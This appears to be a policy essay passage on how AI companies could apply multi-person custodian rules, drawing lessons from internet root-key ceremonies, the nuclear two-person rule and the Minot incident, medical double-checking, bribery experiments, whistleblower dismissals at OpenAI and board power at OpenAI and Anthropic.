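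That April, GlobalSign had to destroy some keys that might have been compromised. Revoking the certificates instead would have invalidated a few million signed PDF documents. An authority can sign from one site, but it has to visit every site to destroy all the active copies of a key. Vermote and a colleague drove across several European countries to one of the sites, passing through police and border checks and stopping at another office to collect secrets from a safe. Vermote's day lasted 18 hours. An auditor watched the company destroy the keys, which is better evidence than a custodian's word that they have erased a share.

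The people with these keys are insiders, and their employer could in principle pressure all of them. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft provide a check from outside the company, because each decides which certificate authorities its browser accepts. When they remove an authority, its custodians still have their keys and can make mathematically valid signatures, but the browsers no longer accept those signatures.

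In 2018, Google, Mozilla and others stopped accepting thousands of certificates from Symantec, which had been one of the world's largest certificate authorities, because of poor auditing and other problems. Symantec had sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, the year before. In June 2024, Google announced similar action against another large authority, Entrust, after a series of compliance failures. Chrome would reject certificates that Entrust issued after a cutoff date that autumn, but would keep accepting older ones until they expired. This gave Entrust's customers time to find another supplier and let Google punish Entrust without breaking their websites.

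Neither sanction required a custodian to speak up or a quorum to agree, but both took effect only after years of problems and gave great power to a few browser companies. Those companies can also relax their demands. In 2020, Mozilla accepted delayed audits as long as certificate authorities promptly disclosed the delay and gave regular updates.

### What an AI company could copy

An AI company could keep the credentials for its model weights in a guarded room and give each custodian only a key to a box. It could then replace a custodian without worrying that they had kept a copy of a share. It could also recruit reserves from outside the company and require custodians to prove every year that they can still act. IANA's experience also suggests replacing custodians on a fixed schedule, because pandemics and deaths are unpredictable.

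The company would need to write its emergency rule in advance, specifying who may bypass the custodians, who must approve the bypass and how soon outsiders will be told. ICANN can risk a rule that lets its staff drill open the boxes because drilling is easy to notice and the root key can eventually be replaced. An AI company with a similar rule might lose the weights before anyone watched the recording.

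Signing ahead would also be much riskier for an AI company. IANA's officers approve a short list of keys, which they can check by comparing one hash, and they know months in advance roughly what they will need to sign. An AI company's engineers open model weights for many purposes, and a safety case for a training run may depend on evidence that does not exist nine months earlier, so granting approvals nine months ahead would come close to having no custodians.

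The greatest difference between internet keys and model weights is that outside computers check what the keys sign. Computers outside ICANN's control check the root key's signatures all day, and browsers check certificates whenever people visit secure sites. A false DNS signature or website certificate does no harm until it reaches somebody's computer, where a researcher may find it and keep it as evidence. When an employee opens model weights inside a company's data centre, no outside computer has to accept a signature first. Publishing scripts and videos would show outsiders the ceremonies that the company chose to hold, but not whether someone had used the weights without one.

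Chips that ran large jobs only with valid signatures would provide part of the missing check. Whoever controlled the list of accepted signers would then have much the same power over AI companies as browser makers have over certificate authorities.

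## What happened to the nuclear two-person rule over time?

The US military has kept its two-person rule for nuclear weapons for decades, but the checks that made it useful weakened after the Cold War. In August 2007, four groups of Air Force personnel in a row failed to notice that missiles bound for a bomber still had nuclear warheads. Inquiries blamed turnover, shortcuts and senior officers focusing on other work, all of which can also happen in a company.

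### Who has to agree

Safety rules issued by the Department of Defense in 1996 require at least two authorised people during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific rule makes an exception. Both must know the task well enough to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step. The rules also require units to keep the number of people involved to a minimum. The U.S. Air Force designates "no-lone zones", where nobody may carry out a task without a second authorised person.

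According to *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991), four officers in two separate launch centres must each decide to launch a land-based missile, and any other centre can send a command to inhibit the launch. It therefore takes more centres to launch a missile than to inhibit a launch.

Some weapons also have permissive action links, the coded locks that inspired proposals for AI chips that check signatures. A crew cannot arm such a weapon without a code from higher in the chain of command, even if two officers agree to break the rules. When Abrams wrote, the US Navy had no such locks on its submarine missiles, so a captain and several officers could physically launch them without permission. Abrams also warned that commanders might hand out codes early in a crisis to avoid delay, which would weaken the locks when they mattered most.

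All these rules bind the crews and handlers, so the two-person rule protects against a rogue subordinate but not a reckless president. The president may order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement. Advisers can object but have no veto, and the officers who receive the order check that it is genuine but don't judge whether it is wise.

### Re-examining the custodians

The Defense Department set up the Personnel Reliability Program in the early 1960s to keep unreliable people away from nuclear weapons. Officials interview each candidate, investigate their background, and review their medical and personnel records. After certifying someone, they continue to watch for problems such as heavy drinking, debt or illness. Commanders can suspend people or remove them permanently. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a review by Congress's audit agency, explains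 that removal is not a punishment and that the program encourages people to step aside when stress or illness might affect their judgement.

Official figures that Abrams collected show about 66,000 removals between 1975 and 1990, an average of 4% of certified personnel each year. The rate peaked in 1978 at 5.0%, or 5,797 of 116,253 people. By 1990 it had fallen to 2.9%, or 1,900 of 66,510. Abrams attributed the fall mainly to drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy that the armed forces introduced in 1981.

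| Reason for removal, 1975–1990 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% |
| Court martial, conviction or contempt for the law | 10,660 | 16% |
| Poor attitude or motivation | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

The annual figures count people whom commanders identified and removed from the nuclear forces, some of them for a poor attitude, and include no estimate of how many unstable people commanders missed. They therefore do not support Abrams's conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were still in the forces at any one time.

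The removal rate is still useful for planning. At the 1990 rate, a group of seven custodians would have a 64% chance of losing at least one member to decertification within five years, not counting resignations, retirements or deaths. This is only a rough guide for an AI company, because its senior staff would probably have fewer drug problems than young soldiers.

Continuous evaluation works only if people report what they see. In January 1989, a Marine guard at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State killed himself on duty. He had talked to colleagues about suicide and reincarnation, but they told investigators they had not reported it because he was always "joking around". A year later, a missile technician from one of the base's submarines killed three people and then himself. His peers knew that he drank heavily, carried an unauthorised gun and talked about killing. Both men were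 still certified for nuclear duties, although neither tried to misuse a nuclear weapon.

To count, a custodian must be reachable, informed, willing and independent. In the technician's case, willingness failed most clearly, because his colleagues had the information but did not pass it on. A Defense Department official told GAO that peer reports rarely alerted supervisors to a problem.

The official records had gaps too. At one site, GAO reviewed 54 personnel files and found that six people had used drugs before joining. The files contained no explanation of why officials had certified these six anyway. The Army reinvestigated people in the most sensitive posts every five years, while the Navy had no such requirement. The department was already drafting stricter rules, including a duty to report colleagues' unreliable behaviour.

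### Six warheads leave Minot

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber was due to carry 12 cruise missiles without warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. The missiles were on two racks of six, called pylons, and one pylon left with its warheads still installed. *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, explains how this happened.

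Staff at Minot had decided to replace one of the scheduled pylons with another whose missiles contained parts that would expire sooner. They updated the movement plan but not the work documents that crews used every day. Those documents still listed the original pylon, and nobody had removed its warheads. Four groups should have caught the mistake:

1. The crew that opened the storage building should have checked every weapon before any other work began. This takes about 45 minutes. They did not do it properly, and people were already connecting the trailer to its towing vehicle during the check.
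2. The convoy crew should have checked the missiles before towing them away.
3. The crew chief at the aircraft should have checked them before accepting the load.
4. The aircrew should have checked every missile before taking off. According to DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*, the navigator inspected only the pylon under the right wing, which had no warheads.

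The bomber then flew to Barksdale, where the weapons sat unnoticed for nine hours, according to *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. A convoy crew there finally followed the procedure and found the warheads.

Four checks are much safer than one only if they are independent, and the checks at Minot were not. The crews probably all believed the missiles were unarmed, and they worked in a unit where shortcuts had become normal. Staff had once marked an unarmed pylon with placards on several sides and orange cones around it, but by 2007 Minot used one sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to record serial numbers and sign a form each time they handed over a bomber's weapons, although it still required this for land-based missile warheads. Some crew members did not think an instruction to "verify" the payload required them to look at it.

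The main condition that failed was being informed, because the crews did not know what they were moving and some did not understand what their check involved. Independence was also weak, because each group relied on an earlier assumption instead of doing its own inspection. The crews were present, and the Board's public account gives no sign that fear or capture kept them from speaking up.

### Twelve years of warnings

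The Air Force took its bombers off daily nuclear alert in 1991. The following year it dissolved Strategic Air Command, which had overseen them, and moved them to a command that mostly ran fighters. In 1995, an advisory committee warned that the remaining nuclear expertise would be "short lived" unless the service deliberately renewed it, because the people with experience in nuclear work would leave.

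By 2007, most of the people who handled the bombers' nuclear weapons had never served on nuclear alert. Crews estimated that they spent 5% to 20% of their time on the nuclear mission. The course for new B-52 crews included no nuclear training flights, and its instructors were not qualified for nuclear missions. In the Air Force headquarters that supported US Strategic Command, 13 of 31 nuclear posts were empty. Across most of the Defense Department, the most senior people who worked mainly on nuclear weapons were now colonels, navy captains or mid-level civil servants.

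The Defense Science Board found much less change among submarine and land-based missile crews, whose units had kept a strong focus on nuclear work. This suggests that the bomber force's problem was partly organisational. A rule is easier to maintain when a unit follows it in its daily work than when it uses it only in occasional exercises.

Inspectors had not noticed the shortcuts. Their nuclear readiness tests sometimes required a unit to prepare only one aircraft. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the Board's inquiry, told senators in 2008 that the inspections had become too narrow to demonstrate readiness, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. Kristensen reported in *Defense Science Board* that a later Board review found progress but recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units.

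In 2014, after further incidents involving the nuclear forces and their senior leaders, the Secretary of Defense ordered two more reviews. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), the reviews found that frequent, intrusive inspections had left units more focused on passing inspections than on making sure people were reliable. This is compatible with Welch's findings, because inspections can be too frequent and still test too little, especially if inspectors spend their time auditing files. The department later changed the reliability inspections to rely less on records and more on questions and practice scenarios.

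The department also reduced its reliability standards to nine essential elements, including continuous monitoring by colleagues, supervisors and commanders. The Air Force moved its guards to a separate program it already used to decide who could carry a gun. It then reconsidered 3,167 guards it had removed or rejected and found 2,628 of them (83%) eligible again.

The old system may have excluded many people for problems they had since resolved, such as an injury that had healed. But the Air Force had also been short of qualified guards, which gave it a reason to be lenient, and any organisation that needs its custodians back at work has the same reason. The Air Force had not yet evaluated the effects of the new rules when GAO reported, so we can't tell from the 83% figure which explanation matters more.

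### Can more guards mean less security?

Minot already had four checks, so a fifth might not have helped. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Sagan (2004) warned that extra guards could even make nuclear sites less secure. He gave three reasons, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes at length.

The first is that one failure can disable everyone. Sagan compared guards to aircraft engines. A second engine can keep a plane flying if the first stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. He assumed that 40% of engine failures would destroy all the engines. Suppose each engine also has a 10% chance of failing, an unrealistically high figure that keeps the arithmetic simple. A plane with one engine then has a 10% chance of crashing. Two engines reduce this to about 8%, but three raise it to 12% and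 four to 15%. Among guards, an insider who helps the attackers is the equivalent of the fire.

People may also do less when they expect others to do the work. Guards, unlike engines, know that they have backups. *Redundancy and Reliability* presents a mathematical model in which this free-riding can make a system with more backups less reliable.

Finally, people may take more risks because they trust the backup. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, four senior managers at the company that made its booster rockets at first supported delaying the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds after an official reminded them that the joint they were worried about had a second rubber seal, but the cold had stiffened both seals.

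The best reply to Sagan is Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). Sagan showed that adding guards can backfire, but whether it does depends on numbers nobody has measured. In his example of shirking, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers everyone's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each additional guard would lower the others' chances by a fraction of their current level, such as 15% or 5%. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

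| Guards | Each newcomer subtracts 15 points | Each newcomer cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each newcomer cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The same arithmetic applies to people who review a request, if all of them must approve it and each can spot a problem. Two reviewers are better than one in every column, but whether a third, fourth or fifth is worth having depends on the column.

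Bunn added that a larger guard force can provide enough staff for a two-person rule. One traitor could be disastrous in a force of five but might make little difference in a force of 20. Guards who expect to win are also more likely to stay and fight. But he agreed with part of Sagan's warning, since hiring quickly can lead to weaker background checks and less training. He recommended mock attacks to measure how well forces of different sizes perform. These are more informative than either theory, although guards behave differently when they know an attack is only a test.

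Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms. Insider threats made extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse. Overconfidence alone did not make extra guards counterproductive, but it left the system more vulnerable to insiders. The simulation relied on assumed relationships, so it shows that Sagan's argument is consistent but does not show how often the problem occurs.

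The Minot incident best fits Sagan's concern about common causes. The crews shared a mistaken belief, and extra checkers who held it would probably have missed the warheads too. Shirking may also have contributed, but the inquiry did not measure it the way experiments on paired checking can. Dumas (2001) had similarly concluded that, in nuclear forces, making groups responsible instead of individuals does not by itself protect against error, illness or malice.

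### Applying this to AI companies

An AI company could require each approver to examine the request independently. Before anyone opened model weights, the approver could check the hash of the file and the code that would use it against the written request, much as the Air Force once matched serial numbers at each handover. The company could sometimes submit a fake bad request to see whether approvers caught it. It could also make one senior person responsible for the system full-time, and keep re-examining custodians after appointing them.

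A company's two-party rule has a similar gap at the top, since the chief executive can usually dismiss both parties. Closing it requires a custodian whom the executive cannot dismiss. The US nuclear system offers no model for this because the president alone can order a launch.

AI companies can copy military discipline only in part. The armed forces can order people to follow a procedure, confine them to a base and court-martial them. A company can dismiss or sue employees, but it cannot stop them from resigning. Military discipline also trains people to carry out valid orders, whereas a custodian with the authority to halt an AI system may need to refuse one. Certification for nuclear duty requires "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty", according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025). A company that required a similar attitude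 toward its models might exclude the people most willing to halt them.

A private employer would also struggle to match the government's vetting. The Defense Department can check government records, review medical files and repeat its investigation every five years. A company has less access to these records and would probably need a government's help to screen custodians for foreign ties. Even with these powers, the department certified the technician at Bangor.

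The largest difference is that model weights, unlike warheads, can be copied. The Air Force could count the six warheads at Barksdale and know it had recovered them all. If someone copied the weights over nine hours without being noticed, the original file would still be in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft.

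## When do custodians stay silent, wave things through or collude?

Shared control can fail even when every custodian is present, as it did at Minot, where everyone was at their post when the warheads left the base. Custodians may be afraid to object, approve requests without examining them, or agree to break the rule together. The records look much the same in all three cases, with a full quorum and a complete set of signatures. Each problem needs its own remedy, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

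### Why a majority can stay silent

Suppose a company needs approval from four of its seven custodians to start a training run, so four refusals block it. Five custodians privately think the run is too dangerous. Each will refuse openly only if enough others do, and will otherwise sign.

| Custodian | Private view | Other refusals needed before this person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A | Against | 0 |
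| B | Against | 1 |
| C | Against | 2 |
| D | Against | 3 |
| E | Against | 4 |
| F and G | In favour | Will not refuse |

A refuses, which is enough for B. Their two refusals persuade C, and D's refusal then blocks the run. E makes it five.

Now suppose A retires. The successor is just as worried about the run but, like B, wants one other person to refuse first. Nobody does, so the run passes by seven votes to none, even though five custodians still oppose it.

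If all five refused together, each would be joined by four others, which is enough even for E, but they need a way to coordinate. Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, distinguishes this problem from one in which people misjudge what their colleagues think. B may know that four colleagues agree and still not want to be the only one on record, so circulating a survey that found five opponents might change nothing.

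A veto can fail for the same reason. OpenAI's guidelines let any one of three senior reviewers block a training run, but if each will refuse only when another does, the run can go ahead even though all three privately object.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had helped investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. All three gave their accounts in public posts, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026):

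- Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.
- Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He said he got no details and nothing in writing.
- Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT staff to remove it.

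They called the reasons pretexts and warned that the dismissals were discouraging their former colleagues from speaking up.

OpenAI denies punishing the three safety researchers it fired for raising concerns. It accused them of a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations the three had sent to its safety leadership, which included continuing to work with outside researchers.

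On October 29, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They set a deadline of November 13 and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

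OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood. People use that setting to hide leaks and for ordinary privacy, and the deleted messages cannot show which reason applied here.

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and cited their handling of information or their contact with outsiders. They disagree about whether that was the real reason and whether the researchers broke any rules. The public statements don't settle either question. The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but they were asking for evidence rather than presenting findings.

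There is no public record of any of the three having a formal vote over training runs, so they were probably not custodians. But custodians rely on people like them to learn what has gone wrong. Even when employees do speak up, executives may not act. The lawmakers, citing the New York Times, wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing could not slow down without delaying the planned releases.

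A dismissal can frighten colleagues whatever the employer's motive, because they respond to what they believe happened. Suppose each of the five opponents in the example has a 20% chance of being willing to refuse alone. The chance that at least one is willing is then 67%. If a dismissal cuts each person's chance to 5%, that figure falls to 23%. Nobody has measured such an effect at OpenAI, and the people warning about it have a stake in the dispute.

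### Making it safer to object

The simplest protection is to stop an employer from dismissing or demoting a custodian for refusing. Cashman cites evidence from Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) that employees complain more when retaliation costs them less. But an employer can still dismiss a custodian for real misconduct, and the OpenAI dispute shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell misconduct from retaliation. A rule could require the company to give its reasons and evidence in writing to an independent reviewer before the dismissal takes effect.

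A secret ballot removes the need for anyone to go first. In the example, it would produce five votes against the run, enough to block it. Small groups are harder to protect, because a unanimous result reveals how everyone voted, and an executive who knows two of three reviewers well can often guess who refused. It helps to announce only whether the request passed. But secrecy makes it difficult to question a custodian who always votes yes.

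A secret ballot helps only people who have a vote. Staff without one usually have to sign their names to a concern before anyone takes it seriously, and they may be willing to do so in a large group. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter against their own board, and NPR reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development.

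Cashman proposes a way to assemble such a group without exposing the people who sign early. He calls it a Social Assurance Contract, and it works as follows:

1. The organiser fixes the exact statement, who may sign it, and how many signatures will trigger publication.
2. People sign privately, giving permission to publish their names under that statement.
3. If enough people sign, the administrator publishes all the names together.
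4. If too few sign, the administrator publishes no names.

The names of the people who have signed are published only if there are at least as many as a required number. Suppose that number is four, and take the five opponents who remain after A retires, who need 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others. The first four can sign safely, since each will appear with at least three others. The fifth, E, might wait, because a list of four that included E would have only three others on it, but E could object openly once the other four names were published.

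The design depends on the administrator keeping the names secret and on retaliation weakening as the group grows. A dishonest administrator could use a false contract to identify dissenters. Splitting the administrator's role cryptographically would reduce this risk, although the people running that system would then be custodians themselves. Cashman's model also assumes that everyone in a group of a given size faces the same exposure to retaliation, whereas a real employer may find it easier to punish a junior engineer than a chief scientist.

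People must also think the contract is likely enough to succeed. Signing takes effort and carries some risk even if nothing is published, so if the chance of publication is one in ten, the benefit of success must be at least ten times as large as that effort and risk. Cashman therefore assumes a committed vanguard, a group that would speak out anyway and can reach the required number on its own when conditions are favourable. Without this vanguard, his proof that the contract brings in more people does not apply.

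Infiltrators are another danger because they can sign and then publicly withdraw. If safety requires four genuine signers and two might be infiltrators, the threshold K has to be six, and five genuine opponents cannot reach that alone. A failed attempt can also be risky. In a group of seven, an employer who learns that three people signed may guess who they were. Cashman's ideal version therefore hides the count and even the fact that the attempt failed.

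The paper is theoretical and includes no trial with real employees. In its worked example, the contract only slightly lowers the point at which people join, from 0.643 on the model's scale if they have to speak openly to 0.618. It loses this advantage if signing has serious drawbacks or success is unlikely.

### Approval without checking

Hospitals have long used a two-person rule, and many require a second nurse to check a child's medicine before the first nurse gives it. Suppose the child weighs 12 kilograms and the prescription is 10 milligrams per kilogram. In an independent check, the second nurse calculates the dose as 120 milligrams before comparing answers with the first. In a primed check, the first nurse asks, "I make it 120, do you agree?" before the second has calculated anything.

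If each nurse misses one error in ten, two nurses checking independently miss one in a hundred. If the second nurse accepts the first's answer without checking 80% of the time, the pair misses about eight in a hundred, hardly better than one nurse alone.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) measured how nurses check doses in practice. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of an Australian children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

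Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 (1.0%) and a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%). For the other 231, they did an incomplete check or none. An auditor counting signatures could have concluded that the rule was working well.

Where the policy required a double check, the odds of an error were 11% lower with one than without, but the range of uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so chance could easily explain the difference. Where a double check was optional, nurses chose one for 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they have asked for. But Westbrook and colleagues did not assign these checks, so more careful nurses may have asked for them more often. Only 36 of the required checks were independent, too few to show how well independent checking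 works.

Other research is mixed. In a randomised trial with a simulated patient, pairs of nurses found more errors than nurses checking alone (AHRQ PSNet, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, 2018). In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama and colleagues (2020) found 13 relevant studies, mostly observational and of uneven quality. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that double-checking reduces errors, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*.

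Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of why nurses do or do not follow the rule to double-check medicines. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse made proper checks less common. Junior nurses hesitated to challenge senior ones, and nurses checked less when they trusted their colleagues or knew the medicine well. At a British children's hospital, nurses completed 11 of 15 checking steps at least 90% of the time. They most often skipped the independent dose calculation, which they completed less than a third of the time.

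*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation and interviews, found that primed checks, in which one nurse tells the other what to expect, were "performative at best" on some children's wards. A nurse giving an unchanged dose explained that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An approver could stop checking for the same reason when an engineer asks for the same access to model weights every week.

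A company can make a check more independent by recording each approver's answers before the approvers talk to each other. The approval system would give both of them the request and the underlying files, then ask them the same questions, such as which files the code will read and where it will send the output. It would reveal the answers only after both had responded, and would hold the request if the answers differed. OpenAI already asks someone from another team to assess the risk of a training run independently. That person could record a risk estimate before reading the training team's conclusion.

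Independent checks take time. Even the mostly primed checks that Westbrook and colleagues observed took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. An approver who spends ten minutes on each of 50 daily requests needs more than eight hours a day. Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving independent checks for riskier situations and providing enough staff to do them. For an AI company, that would mean automating routine access where possible, so that approvers see few enough requests to examine each one.

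### Agreeing to break the rule

Two people who both understand a request may still break the rule together if they both gain from it. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, tested this with pairs of students in Germany. One student rolled a die and reported the number. The partner saw the report, then rolled another die and reported that number. Both rolled in private, so nobody could check their reports. If the reports matched, each student earned that many euros; otherwise, neither earned anything. Each pair played 20 rounds.

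Honest players would match about one time in six. The next table shows how often they reported a match under different payment rules.

| Payment rule | Reported matches |
|---|---|
| Expected from honest players | 17% |
| Both partners earn the number they match | 82% |
| The second partner earns €1 for any match | 61% |
| The second partner earns €1 whatever happens | 42% |
| One person rolls twice and earns the number alone | 55% |

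Students lied more in pairs than alone when both partners shared the gain equally. Half of the second players in those pairs reported a match in all 20 rounds, which would almost never happen by chance. Some pairs seem to have coordinated without speaking. In one pair, both partners reported 4 for five rounds. The first then reported 4 again, but the second reported 6, apparently to suggest a more profitable number.

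Weisel and Shalvi repeated the main comparison with students in Britain and got similar results, even when they doubled the payments. Adding £2 to everyone's pay regardless of what they reported seemed to reduce lying, although the evidence for that was weaker. The experiments tested each payment rule on 20 pairs, and only the researchers lost money from the lies. Custodians have more to lose and may face investigation, although in 2014 the US Air Force found that dozens of nuclear missile officers had shared test answers.

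An approver who owns shares in an AI company or receives a bonus for a launch gains from the same release as the engineer requesting it. The payment results suggest paying approvers a fixed salary instead, which would weaken that shared interest. This would not eliminate collusion, since pairs in which one partner had nothing to gain still reported two and a half times as many matches as honest players would have.

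Companies and governments often require two officials to approve a decision, a rule known as the four-eyes principle, partly to make bribery harder. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it with 192 participants in Munich. A player acting as a firm could offer a bribe. An official who accepted it could keep the money and do nothing, or do the firm a favour that cost the official a little and harmed the public a lot. The same people played together for ten rounds, so an official who did the favour could hope for more bribes.

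In some groups, two officials decided together. If they disagreed, they learned each other's choice and decided again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. Either official could block the favour by continuing to refuse.

With one official, 25% of possible deals ended in a favour. With two, 47% did when each received the full bribe and 42% did when they split it. If each official had independently agreed a quarter of the time, both would have agreed only about 6% of the time. In many deals, one official first opposed the favour and then gave way. When the officials initially disagreed, 73% of deals still ended in a favour if each got the full bribe, and 53% if they split it. Only about 12% of their messages mentioned the harm to others.

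An official who opposed the favour could still be dishonest, because refusing at that stage meant keeping the bribe and cheating the firm. Schikora's pairs may have become better at protecting a profitable relationship rather than less honest. Either way, the result for the public was the same, and the veto did little to prevent it.

*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) put the second person on the side paying the bribe, so that two people had to agree to pay it. This made no difference when they played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. The result is only indirect evidence about people who approve requests, but it counts against any general claim that a second person encourages corruption.

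The difference may come from whether the two people could talk. According to Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, they could in Schikora's experiment but not in Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's. Horten tested this with 177 people, most of them students, in an experiment where a bribe succeeded only if two officials both accepted it. Without messages, each official accepted about half the bribes, and both accepted 25% of the time, as expected if they decided independently. When they could exchange messages for 30 seconds, each still accepted about half, but both accepted 41% of the time.

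Horten's work is a student seminar paper, and participants received snacks instead of money. The only harm to society was a torn sheet of blank paper. The statistical test also did not account for each participant making several decisions. The finding fits the two larger experiments, but it needs a stronger test.

Banning all discussion between approvers would be a mistake, because they may need to share facts that one of them has missed. Recording their answers before they talk would preserve evidence of an early refusal. An outside reviewer could then check every case in which a recorded no became a yes. In Schikora's experiment, this rule would have flagged about half of the corrupt deals if nobody had changed their behaviour in response. It would have missed the other half, in which both officials agreed from the start. Assigning approvers at random and changing the pairs often would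 make those agreements harder to arrange.

Recorded answers could also expose frightened custodians if their employer could read them. An outside auditor could instead hold the answers and tell the company only whether the request had passed. The auditor could then look for a custodian who never refuses, or a pair whose early disagreements always end in approval. The company should not be able to choose or dismiss the auditor, for the same reason it should not be able to dismiss a custodian who refuses.

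## How does a board lose the power to halt an AI company?

A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, so its members are obvious candidates for custodians whom the executive cannot dismiss. But a board's formal power (what the charter, contracts and the law allow it to order) can differ greatly from its usable power (what it can get people to do in time). A board with the right to stop a training run cannot do so if nobody tells the directors about a danger until the run has finished, or if the engineers ignore the order.

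Boards lose power in four main ways:

- Seats stay empty, and the missing votes change who has a majority.
- New members replace old ones and are less able or less willing to object.
- Someone amends the rules that gave the board its power or committed the company to stop.
- Staff and investors refuse to follow a valid decision.

OpenAI and Anthropic have provided examples of each since 2023.

### Empty seats

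If a board action needs a fixed number of votes, each vacancy makes it harder to pass. But a vacancy can make the action easier to pass if it needs a majority of the directors then serving, because fewer votes are enough.

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023, so a majority was five. Three directors left that year and nobody replaced them, which lowered the majority to four. On November 17, four of the remaining six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman.

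At Anthropic, a vacancy weakened the group of directors meant to provide a check. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, fills four of the board's seven seats. On April 14, 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority of the board. In May, Jay Kreps, another director chosen by the trust, resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that his seat was still empty in early October.

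At the time, the board had equal numbers of trust directors and other directors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. The table shows which group would win if each voted as a bloc and the two disagreed.

| Trust's directors | Other directors | Result of a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | The trust's directors win |
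| 3 | 3 | The chief executive decides |
| 2 | 3 | The other directors win |

Amodei presumably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but he could have broken one over a training run. The trust's majority had lasted less than seven weeks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes the trust's directors as a majority of the board's "authorized members", a count that includes empty seats.

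The trust could end the tie by appointing somebody, but it had vacancies of its own during those months.

### When staff and investors refuse to follow

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave the public no examples. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to employees who wanted to follow him. Most of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

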